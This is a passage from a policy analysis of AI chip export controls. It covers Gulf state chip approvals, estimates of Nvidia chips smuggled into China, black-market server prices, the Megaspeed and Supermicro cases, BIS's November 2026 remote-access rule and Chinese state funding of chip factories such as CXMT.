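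Military support is the other part of the exchange. BIS named Emirati help in Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, as a reason for the July 2026 upgrade. The UAE had carried out dozens of airstrikes, intercepted hundreds of missiles and helped to keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz. After the war began, Emirati officials went directly to the White House to ask for the change, according to a Wall Street Journal account carried by Hindustan Times. They cited India, which had gained trade benefits after the United States named it a Major Defense Partner in 2016. But the UAE had its own reasons for the airstrikes, which should not be read as a trade for chips. It had lobbied against the war and turned to fighting after Iran's retaliatory drones hit it. Democrats in Congress have asked whether an Emirati investment in a Trump family company also played a part in the upgrade,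 and the White House denies any conflict of interest.

What the Gulf states give up to get chips goes largely to the US government, which writes the export controls, whereas smuggling premiums go to middlemen. Washington therefore has a reason to keep approving sales, which helps the Gulf buyers because their licences can lapse.

### Who gets fewer chips

Nvidia does not publish sales to governments separately. It groups sovereign programmes with regional cloud companies, enterprises and others in a category that brought in $47.5 billion in the quarter to October 2026, or 44% of data-centre sales. The sovereign share is therefore below 44%, and probably far below, since the category includes the fast-growing private cloud companies. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors in August that the category would make up "roughly half" of the business (Estrada, 2026,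 *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*), a figure readers could easily mistake for the government share. Sovereign revenue more than tripled, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Signals Business as Usual Under Interim CEO*, but the share cannot be calculated from a growth rate without a starting figure.

The approvals allow a better estimate. The Institute for Progress expected US companies to produce the equivalent of 6.9 million B300s in 2026. Against that output, and assuming that the approved chips are of similar power, the Gulf's permissions look like this:

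| Approval | Chips | Share of one year's output |
|---|---|---|
| G42 and Humain, November 2025 | 70,000 | 1.0% |
| Qatar, November 2026 | 300,000 | 4.3% |
| UAE framework, yearly maximum | 500,000 | 7.2% |

These figures are maximums, and the Qatari chips may take several years to arrive. American companies would also own much of the total. If, within a single year, G42 received its full 20% of the UAE's maximum, QAI received 100,000 chips and Humain received 35,000, the three would receive 235,000 chips in total, or 3.4% of output.

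About 18% of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to countries other than the United States and China, according to Epoch AI's import data, and the Gulf shares that remainder with Europe, Japan, India and Southeast Asia. Import data show where chips are, not who owns them. A Microsoft server in Abu Dhabi counts towards both the UAE's imports and Microsoft's holdings. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Google alone held the equivalent of an estimated 5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. G42's 35,000 chips would come to roughly 80,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.6% of Google's stock.

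Gulf purchases have so far been too small to reshape the market, but in a year when factories cannot raise output, they still leave some other buyers without chips. Large cloud companies protect their place in the queue by signing contracts years ahead, so the buyers most likely to wait are smaller cloud firms and research institutions that cannot commit so early. When an American company puts its own chips in Qatar or the UAE, other buyers may lose nothing, because the company might otherwise have installed the same chips in Texas.

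Gulf sales do little harm to US buyers only if the American buyers next in the queue lack the power to use the chips. The best argument for the sales is that, when power is scarcer than chips, a chip is more useful in Abu Dhabi than in a warehouse waiting for an American grid connection. But with memory makers sold out for 2027 and packaging still tight, there are probably enough American buyers with sites ready to use the chips at once. Matching investment does not solve the problem either, because an American data centre funded by Emirati money needs chips from the same factories and so adds to the queue.

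Sovereign demand may have a larger effect on competition between chipmakers. Google and Amazon design many of their own chips, but Gulf state companies do not. The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* reports Jensen Huang as saying that Nvidia accounts for an estimated 40% of capital spending by the major cloud providers and about 80% among other AI infrastructure operators. If those figures are right, Nvidia can expect roughly twice as much from a dollar spent by Humain as from a dollar spent by Google. Humain has also signed deals with AMD, whose chips need the same US approvals, but no rival matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training.

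### Should American buyers come first?

The GAIN AI Act, which the Senate attached to its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to US customers before selling them to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Nvidia opposed it, and Congress left it out of the final bill that December. It would have had little effect on sales to the Gulf, because the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar are not under a US arms embargo.

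The rules for China keep a milder version of the idea. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), companies that want to sell Nvidia's H200 in China must show that the exports will not reduce the chip capacity available to US customers. This is hard to check from chip counts alone. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a method for converting chip sales into the memory, packaging and wafers they use, so that analysts can test the claim against world supply.

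BIS set no such test for the UAE. In its July 2026 rule, it described the new access as "without compromising U.S. digital infrastructure buildout", but the rule has no procedure for checking this. The argument for adding a test is that a licence-free buyer backed by a sovereign fund can wait longer in a queue than almost anyone. But formal priority for American buyers would give Gulf states a reason to doubt that their orders will arrive, and the matching investment depends on their confidence. State companies' share is around 3% of output even at the ceiling, so a priority rule would free few chips for Americans. The case for a test would be stronger if the UAE reached its 500,000 chips a year and Humain's plan for 400,000 went ahead.

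On 20 November 2026 President Trump threatened a cruder measure, a tax on American companies that build data centres abroad. The tax would spare G42 and Humain but hit American companies with data centres near theirs, including the owners of the sites for up to 200,000 of Qatar's chips. The Commerce Department announced the Qatari approval three days later, so the administration's aims were not entirely consistent.

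### Could the chips reach China?

The Biden administration limited Gulf sales mainly because it feared diversion, in which a licensed buyer passes chips on to someone without a licence. Emirati and Saudi links with China gave the fear some basis. G42 has sold its investments in Huawei, but Emirati state funds such as Mubadala still invest in China, and Huawei's cloud business has operated in Saudi Arabia since 2023. Critics of the 2025 framework also complained that it raised the yearly limit from an earlier proposal of 100,000 chips to 500,000 without requiring tighter security in return.

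As a condition of approval, G42 and Humain had to accept "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the Commerce Department did not list. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities, and the BIS exemption does not override the rules on forbidden users and uses. The National (2026) reported that Emirati assurances that the chips would stay out of the wrong hands were vital to the approval. The New Lines Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, argued that tiered security rules could allow large sales while guarding against diversion.

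The strongest safeguard may be what the buyer stands to lose. A smuggler risks the servers and a penalty, but a state company also risks its future supply. At April 2026 prices, a hypothetical diversion of 1,000 eight-chip servers would make a profit of $400 million, after the $50,000 per server assumed earlier for transport. If caught, the company would lose the $550 million that the servers were worth and perhaps its access to new American chips. If that access is worth $10 billion to G42, about a third of the Abu Dhabi campus's expected cost of more than $30 billion, the diversion is profitable on average only if the chance of discovery is below 4%. At the roughly $3 million per server quoted in late November 2026, the threshold rises to 19%. The deterrent is strong, but it weakens as scarcity in China pushes up the price.

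This calculation applies to the company's owners, but an employee or contractor who sells a few servers keeps the money and bears little of the loss, so inspections and serial-number checks still matter. The calculation also does not cover Chinese customers who rent chips without moving them, a practice BIS addressed in its November 2026 rule on remote access.

Other critics worry less about the UAE's intentions than about its ability to protect a data centre. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argued after the July upgrade that being a good partner against Iran does not show that a country can keep a data centre secure. During the war, attackers struck two Amazon Web Services facilities in the UAE in March 2026, and in September the company said that it could not restore data held only in one of its zones there. Such attacks do not help China, but they can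 cut American tenants off from compute abroad when they need it.

### Does selling to the Gulf keep Huawei out?

Supporters of the sales reply that refusing them would push the Gulf towards China. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026), written for the Middle East Institute, argues that the agreements give emerging markets a reason to choose American technology over Chinese technology. Once a data centre runs on Nvidia chips and American cloud services and software, changing supplier means rebuilding much of the system. In this view, the licences extend American control because the United States can attach conditions to each new generation of chips.

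The argument that Gulf states would otherwise have bought Chinese chips depends on whether Huawei could have filled the orders. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Even 4% of everything US companies were expected to make is about 276,000 B300-equivalents, fewer than Qatar's order alone, and Huawei has Chinese customers to serve first. For the next few years, a Gulf state that the United States turned away would therefore mostly have fewer chips rather than Chinese ones. The argument fits the 2030s better, but only if Huawei can get the memory it needs. Epoch AI thought that without foreign memory, Huawei's output might fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028.

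Dependence also gives the United States less leverage than it first appears to. A lapsed licence stops new deliveries, but chips already installed keep working. The pressure on G42 is therefore greatest while it is still expanding, as it will be in April 2027, and fades if expansion stops. The Gulf is also gaining leverage of its own by owning shares in American AI companies and hosting compute they rely on. Soliman told EnterpriseAM that there was "a genuine lock-in effect" between American cloud companies and the Gulf, and that the region was gaining an autonomy "that no single external power can fully gatekeep". Both may be true, but the lock-in gives Washington less leverage as the Gulf's autonomy grows.

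The record on Huawei is mixed. G42 gave up its Huawei holdings while it was seeking American chips, as supporters of the sales would hope. In Saudi Arabia, Huawei's cloud was already running when Humain won its licence, and approval of the chips has not required the kingdom to close it.

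## Smuggled and rented chips

Gulf buyers get advanced chips by persuading the US government to license the sale. Chinese companies cannot get licences for Nvidia's best processors, so those that want them buy smuggled chips inside China or rent chips in data centres abroad. Exporting the chips without a licence breaks US law, but Chinese law does not stop anyone reselling them in Shenzhen. Renting appeared to be legal until November 2026, when BIS moved to restrict it.

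### How many chips smugglers have moved

Nobody records smuggled chips, so every total is an estimate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed, estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents of smuggled chips reached China through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI compute at the time, roughly as much as xAI had, and about a third of all the compute in China. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would have made up most of China's compute.

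Epoch AI estimated smuggling using evidence from both outside and inside China. Outside China, it compiled indictments and press reports about chips that had left legitimate supply chains in 2024 and 2025. These cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). It then lowered the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, and raised it because investigators miss many cases. Its median estimate was about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

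The size of the upward adjustment depends on the detection rate, which is the share of diverted compute that has been discovered. Epoch AI assumed a median of 25%. Its main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, though a note puts the upper limit at 60%. Epoch AI set the median partly by drawing on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, where detection rates are about 25% and 33%. Drug smuggling would be a worse comparison, because investigators who catch a repeat chip exporter can also trace that exporter's earlier shipments.

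Nearly the whole published range comes from the assumed share of smuggled chips that the allegations cover, which nobody can observe. Suppose 150,000 of the alleged H100e did reach China. If that was 80% of the true total, smugglers moved 188,000. If it was 25%, they moved 600,000, and if it was 10%, they moved 1.5 million.

For the Chinese end of the trade, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. It assumed between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025, most of them selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Reporters can find dealers, who need customers, but not companies that arrange their own imports, so Epoch AI guessed that 82% of the chips pass through dealers and scaled up its estimate to cover the rest. The median was about 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

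The headline figure is a weighted average of the two halves, with more weight on the diversion cases. Averaging narrows the range, which is justified only if the two halves have different sources of error. Both are based partly on the same chips, so the range should probably be a little wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Two earlier estimates are lower but overlap with this one. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended that work to 2025.

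| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | Total H100e through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 (20,000–800,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS figure | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's total is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's in chips and 47% higher in H100e. The gap is wider in H100e because Epoch AI assumed that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer B200s and B300s, each of which counts as several H100s. The Financial Times had found that the B200 was the most popular and most widely available model on the black market that summer.

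The similarity of the three results supports them less than it seems to, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed the CNAS method for counting dealers. CNAS researchers also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, and the advertised stock implied around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. They described these data as patchy and probably unreliable.

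Customs records offer a check that does not rely on dealers or indictments. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers have a reason to mislead Malaysian customs, but importers have little reason to mislead Chinese officials. If the $3.2 billion difference was spent on the same mix of chips as in the largest case on Epoch AI's list, it would amount to about 180,000 H100e, a little over a quarter of the estimated total.

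Two countries' trade figures can also disagree for reasons other than smuggling, such as when one records where goods were made and the other where they were sent. If importers declared the inflated Chinese price, the same sum would represent fewer chips. The data are consistent with large-scale smuggling through Malaysia but don't prove it, and they don't cover other routes.

### Supermicro and Megaspeed

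Two cases, both still allegations, account for 252,000 of the 282,000 H100e on Epoch AI's list. Without them, the list totals about 30,000 H100e. Even if just 10% of smuggled compute were detected, the full amount would be only about 300,000 H100e.

In the larger case, US prosecutors accuse several people at Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to a company that passed them on to China. The indictment gives a value, $510 million, only for the servers that arrived in April and May 2025. But prosecutors wrote that the intermediary could not have stored or used so many servers, and that brokers sent most of them to China. Epoch AI therefore assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion was diverted.

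Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 processors. Epoch AI counted the difference of 50,000 as possibly diverted, but allowed for the chance that none of them went to China. Some could have been in storage or on their way to a data centre.

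The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and the Justice Department later took over. In November 2026 the two departments confirmed a criminal investigation and disclosed that Nvidia had put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. The New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed nevertheless kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months. Nvidia replied that the Commerce Department had permitted the shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Megaspeed says it follows all applicable laws, and Nvidia said in December 2025 that its review had found no evidence of diversion.

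### What a smuggled server costs

The price of a server with eight B300 chips is the best public measure of how hard it has become to get one. The late 2025 and April 2026 prices below come from traders who spoke to Reuters, whose report ran in The Standard. Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* gives the mid-2026 price, which traders told the Financial Times. The Insider's *WP* and Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (2026) both report the autumn price, which Washington Post reporters got by asking at an electronics market in Shenzhen.

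| Date | Price in China | US price in the same account | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan (about $570,000) | $500,000 | 1.1 |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | $550,000 | 1.8 |
| Mid-2026 | Over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | $400,000 | 2.8 |
| Late September 2026 | $2 million | $500,000–600,000 | 3.3–4 |
| Late November 2026 | $3–3.4 million | $500,000–600,000 | 5–6.8 |

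The autumn figures are asking prices, and the September figure is one trader's recollection. The sources also give different US prices. Nvidia does not publish one, and servers with the same eight chips can differ in their processors, memory, networking and support. The $500,000–600,000 estimate is from Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

The disagreement over the US price matters most for late 2025. If a server sold for $500,000 in the US and transport cost an illustrative $50,000, a smuggler made about $20,000 on each server delivered, so smuggling was profitable only if expected losses were below about 4% of shipments. At a US price of $400,000, that limit rises to about 23%. Enforcement before 2026 was therefore hardly an obstacle if the higher price is right, and a real but modest one if the lower price is.

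Enforcement then raised the price by removing sellers, notably through the Supermicro prosecution of March 2026. Taiwan and Malaysia also began checking suspicious shipments more closely, and delivery times grew longer, according to Dagens PS's *Förbjudna Nvidia-chip säljs dyrt på svarta marknaden*, a Swedish account of the Financial Times report. The remaining sellers could charge more because they faced more risk and fewer competitors.

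Demand rose at the same time, so not all of the increase is due to enforcement. Morgan Stanley estimated that Chinese models' share of global token use (tokens are the pieces of text that AI models process) rose from 5% to 32% in the year to March 2026. More buyers also turned to the B300 because they doubted that the weaker H200 would ever arrive legally. In the same months, as buyers looked for substitutes, the price of the RTX 6000 Pro, an Nvidia workstation card, rose from about 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000.

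In 2024 it was often cheaper to rent Nvidia chips in China than in the United States, which suggests that smuggled chips were plentiful. By mid-2026 Chinese rental prices had reached or passed American ones, a sign of the same shortage.

Rents also cast doubt on the highest quotes. In April 2026 a B300 server in China cost up to 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract. At that rent, a buyer who paid 7 million yuan would need 37 months to recover the price, before electricity and staff. At 20 million yuan, the price a Shenzhen trader quoted in November, it would take 105 months, longer than the chips are likely to stay competitive. Either rents have risen several times over since April, or few buyers pay what the traders ask. One trader told the Post that demand is very low above a certain price.

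A high price therefore suggests that fewer servers are getting through, but it does not show how many still arrive. The premium per server has risen from about $70,000 to about $2.5 million, so a smuggler can now earn as much from one server as from 35 in late 2025.

### Who pays

Most of the evidence about buyers concerns private companies. The clearest case is Hao Global, a Houston business whose owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. More than $50 million in bank transfers from China funded the operation, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*. The transfers do not show whose money it was. Savov reports in *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips* that prosecutors allege two other men in the case conspired with employees of a Chinese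 AI company and a Hong Kong logistics firm.

Some private buyers are not AI companies. One broker told reporters that a Chinese maker of electrical appliances had placed a $120 million order for 2,400 H100s. The Information reported in December 2025 that the AI laboratory DeepSeek had used smuggled Nvidia chips to develop a new model, according to The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026).

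The evidence on state telecom companies is one report, in Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, that B300 chips were found in a data centre used by state-owned China Telecom. The company could have used the data centre without buying the chips, so the find does not show that it paid a smuggler.

In 2025, US officials identified dozens of Chinese companies as security risks for selling restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities, but did not add them to the Entity List, according to an anonymous source in a news report reposted by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. If the account is right, public money bought some of these chips, since the state funds most Chinese universities. The evidence is weak because it comes from a single anonymous source.

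Military bodies appear in the evidence as users of rented chips. The New York Times reported in November 2026 that Megaspeed might have indirectly helped a laboratory with links to the Chinese military by renting computing capacity to the internet company Alibaba. Alibaba called any suggestion that it serves the military groundless and said its cloud contracts forbid military use. Some companies licensed to buy H200s also have alleged military links, but those sales are legal.

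State bodies appear more often as users of restricted chips than as buyers, and nobody has published a record of a government paying a smuggler from its budget. But a state can help smugglers without buying from them.

### The Ministry of State Security

Several news outlets have repeated the claim that China's main spy agency, the Ministry of State Security, made evading chip controls a priority. Buckley and Barnes first reported it in *China's spies set sights on AI semiconductors years before Nvidia scandal* (The New York Times, November 2026), citing anonymous current and former security and intelligence officials from governments in Asia, Europe and the United States.

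According to these officials, the campaign has run for at least two years. The minister, Chen Yixin, created a working team that reports directly to him. The team helps Chinese companies acquire advanced chips and smuggle them into the country, and collects intelligence on the chip industry and its supply chains. The Central Science and Technology Commission, a Communist Party body, coordinates the wider effort to overcome foreign restrictions on technology. Its chairman, Ding Xuexiang, is one of the seven men on the party's top committee.

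A public article by Chen confirms the ministry's priority, but the claim about smuggling rests on the anonymous officials. In April 2026 he wrote in a party journal that his ministry should "deepen the struggle against blockades" and work on technologies that China cannot get "by asking, buying or pleading". He did not mention smuggling, and his words could equally describe an effort to develop Chinese substitutes. The officials' governments have an interest in showing that China breaks the rules, but Buckley and Barnes drew on several officials from more than one country.

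US officials also allege that Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang, worked with the ministry to spy on Nvidia's chief executive. China has rejected the espionage claims as "pure fabrication". Even if true, the claims do not show that the ministry paid for Megaspeed's chips.

The reported help would matter most by reducing the risk of losing a shipment, since a spy agency can supply cover companies and warn smugglers of an investigation. That can be worth more than a subsidy. At April 2026 prices, if transport costs $50,000 and a smuggler who is caught loses the server and pays a $550,000 penalty, cutting the chance of losing a server from 50% to 25% would lower the break-even sale price from $1.7 million to about $970,000.

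### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can rent chips abroad without importing them. For example, an operator in Malaysia might buy Nvidia servers at the ordinary price and install them in Johor, the state next to Singapore. The Chinese customer then sends its data and software over the network and gets the results back. Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, told AFP (in an article published by The Korea Times) that the chips could sit in Johor in full compliance with the rules "while a customer in Shenzhen logs in".

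US rules barred Chinese companies from buying the chips for their own data centres abroad, as BIS confirmed in mid-2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). The rules left a gap because they covered who received the chips but, at least as BIS enforced them, not who used them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips after BIS restricted sales to China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

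Renting is also much cheaper than buying a smuggled server. A rental company in Johor pays perhaps $550,000 for a server that traders in Shenzhen were offering at $3 million, and charges customers only enough to cover its own costs and profit. Some users probably still buy smuggled servers because they cannot send their data abroad or do not want a foreign company to see what they are doing. Others may fear that a change in US policy will cut off their access to rented ones, as happened in November 2026.

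In June 2025, Malaysia's government looked into press reports that a Chinese company was training language models in Malaysia. The next month it began to require permits for US-made AI chips entering or leaving the country, according to Wong, in *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips*. In the summer of 2026, Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, said that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand.

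The smuggling estimates leave out rented chips, and the number of rented chips is hard to establish because operators do not publish lists of their customers. Nvidia found 86,000 processors at the sites of one operator, Megaspeed. If these were the same mix as the ones Nvidia could not find, they came to about 190,000 H100e. That is nearly 30% of Epoch AI's estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025, though Megaspeed may also have had customers outside China.

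### Who finances the offshore sites

Alibaba lent money to Megaspeed through subsidiaries in June 2024 and remains its biggest customer, according to Financial Times findings reported in UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. The tenant therefore helped to pay for the data centre, which suggests that Chinese demand came before the sites. In the Gulf, by contrast, state companies invest in tenants to fill their data centres.

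Chinese state money may have entered Megaspeed through 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud firm. Megaspeed grew out of an offshore unit that 7Road set up in Singapore in 2023, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, which describes 7Road as "backed by state investors". *Cotton to Lutnick* (2025), from the office of US Senator Tom Cotton, calls 7Road government-owned and Megaspeed its spin-off. Nvidia said in December 2025 that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders and that its owners and operations were entirely outside China. These statements could all be accurate if the ownership changed after 2023, but state investment in a former parent company does not show that the state paid for the chips.

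A Malaysian data centre called A201, due to open in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's most advanced servers, is expected to serve a large Chinese technology company. The New York Times reported that its operator is a client of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used to lead and his sons now run. This raises a question about conflicts of interest, because Lutnick's department writes the rules that decide whether the data centre can serve its intended customer. The client relationship does not show that Cantor financed the data centre.

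### The November 2026 rule

BIS released its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These are companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule treats state-owned and private tenants alike.

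Twelve million TPP is a low limit. National Law Review calculated that it equals 758 H200s. Only 223 B300s, or 28 servers, would reach it, and they would cost about $15 million at April's US price. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS has formally withdrawn, would have let each customer import more than twice as much a year without a licence.

The limit applies to the total access that a data centre gives to such companies, not to each tenant. It also covers linked data centres, which share resources and work as a single unit, so an operator cannot get round it by splitting a large training run between two buildings. An operator could still serve many small Chinese customers from separate sites, each below the limit, but providing 100,000 H100e this way would take about 132 sites.

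BIS expects sellers to obtain the data centre's checks on its tenants, including whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt first. A data centre that later starts serving Chinese tenants also needs a licence, because BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer. Existing sites above the limit have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS will judge applications case by case, according to the National Law Review (2026).

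A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these five countries, and the Commerce Secretary can add others, as set out in A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier reports each shipment monthly. The Commerce Department also said it might restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That month Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

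The limit on rented compute has one exemption, for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to rank and suggest products or posts. The operator can serve such a system without a licence if someone files a report with BIS. A system that does anything else, such as generating text or images, does not qualify. The same B300 can do both jobs, so BIS will depend on honest reports or inspections to tell them apart.

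Nvidia had set its own, looser limit earlier that month, telling data centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. Under that limit, a site with 10,000 B300s could have rented 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, while the BIS rule lets it rent them 222 without a licence.

### Can BIS regulate a rental?

BIS's legal power to do all this is disputed. BIS regulates exports of goods, software and technology, and a customer who rents computing time receives none of these. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that BIS took this position in earlier guidance on cloud computing. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over remote access, which Congress has not passed. A court might reasonably ask why BIS wanted a new law if it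 already had the power.

BIS's best argument is that the rule controls the chips and uses the rental only to decide which chips need a licence. Export rules have long depended on what a buyer will do with a product, and BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". The argument is stronger for new sales than for chips already in a foreign data centre, whose operator may have had no part in the original export. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition those operators would break by carrying on without a licence.

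BIS has also argued that some of these rentals were illegal all along. Since October 2023, sellers have needed a licence to export advanced chips "for" a company with its headquarters in China. BIS now reads this as covering chips in a foreign data centre where such a company uses more than half of the computing capacity, and has told companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review doubted that the ban had existed for three years without anyone knowing. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) similarly states that the earlier rules "arguably" did not stop remote access. BIS could fall back on its reading if a court strikes down the new limit, but it would cover only data centres where Chinese tenants are the main users.

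Disagreement inside the US government adds to the doubt. BIS's *News and Updates* describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has accused Lutnick of ignoring the flow of chips to China. This does not make the rule unlawful, but BIS, which has to enforce it, may not have wanted it.

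### What the rule leaves open

The rule covers only data centres outside the United States, so it doesn't limit how many chips a Chinese company can rent in Texas. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued in an article for CNAS that the United States should rent AI chips to China instead of selling them. A cloud provider can cut off a customer's access, while a buyer keeps the chip, and American authorities can supervise a data centre in Texas more easily than one in Johor. But a customer can still train a model before losing access and take it home.

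Enforcement is the larger weakness. BIS had a budget of $191 million in 2025, when CNAS supported a White House request to raise it to $313 million. CNAS calculated that the probable profits from just three reported smuggling cases, about $140 million, were more than double what BIS spent on enforcing export controls in a year. BIS now also has to check who rents computing time in data centres around the world. CNAS proposed equipping chips with software that lets their owners prove the chips are not in China. That would help against smuggling but not rental, because a rented chip is where its owner says it is.

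A rule that closes the rental market could also supply smugglers with both customers and chips. Operators that lose their Chinese tenants will have chips to let or sell, and thousands of B300s went up for resale in November 2026. Each of those servers is worth several times more in Shenzhen than in Johor. Transferring them now requires a licence, even within Malaysia, but smugglers ignore that requirement.

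## Subsidised chip factories in China

Smuggled and rented chips are made abroad, and a prosecution or a new BIS rule can cut off the supply within months, but a factory inside China keeps working as long as it has machines, materials and engineers. Since 2014 the Chinese state has paid for such factories largely by buying shares in them.

### How the money reaches a factory

New chip factories usually raise money from shareholders before they borrow, because they have nothing to sell for years and banks are reluctant to lend until the owners have put in money that would absorb the first losses. The Big Fund provides part of that money. Its three phases have raised about 687 billion yuan ($95 billion), half of it in the third.

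By 2021 the fund had invested $39 billion, according to *Taking Stock of China's Semiconductor Industry* (2021), a paper by the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chip industry's lobby group. The fund put 69.7% of this into front-end manufacturing, the stage at which factories build circuits on wafers, to raise China's share of world production. Later phases have put more into the companies that supply factories with equipment and materials.

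Cities and provinces run their own funds. The association counted more than 15, totalling $25 billion. They often invest alongside the Big Fund and state companies, so it can be hard to tell whose money is in a factory. *China's semiconductor subsidies in comparative perspective* (Sauvage and Steidl, 2022) has a diagram of state ownership of Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest foundry. The diagram includes the Big Fund, the Ministry of Finance, the Beijing city government, China Mobile and the state tobacco company.

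State-owned banks then lend to the chipmakers. The OECD reported in June 2026 that these banks make most corporate loans in China, at rates close to the country's one-year benchmark. Those rates are normal for safe borrowers, so they are generous for a company that has never made a profit.

Tax relief helps a factory only once it makes a profit. On a profit of 33 billion yuan, a tax rate ten percentage points lower saves 3.3 billion yuan. A factory that is not yet profitable sells chips for less than they cost to make, and its shareholders cover the difference while its engineers learn to make the chips more cheaply.

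### CXMT, from 10 million yuan to a stock-market listing

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) went through all of these steps. It makes dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the working memory of phones, computers and servers. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron had long held over 90% of that market when CXMT started up in Hefei, eastern China, in June 2016. The city's investment vehicle began with 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million), according to City News Service's *China Industrial Support Turns to Equity Investment From Cash Splash*. CXMT had no products or customers. Hefei took shares instead of giving grants, so it bore the same risk as private investors and kept a claim on any later profit.

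CXMT spent some of its money on technology and expertise from other companies. According to Dagong, a Chinese credit-rating agency, CXMT acquired technical files from Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker, and licensed DRAM patents from Infineon. It also hired experienced engineers from Micron, Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC. This let CXMT skip much of the basic research and avoid the patent lawsuits faced by Fujian Jinhua, another Chinese DRAM start-up.

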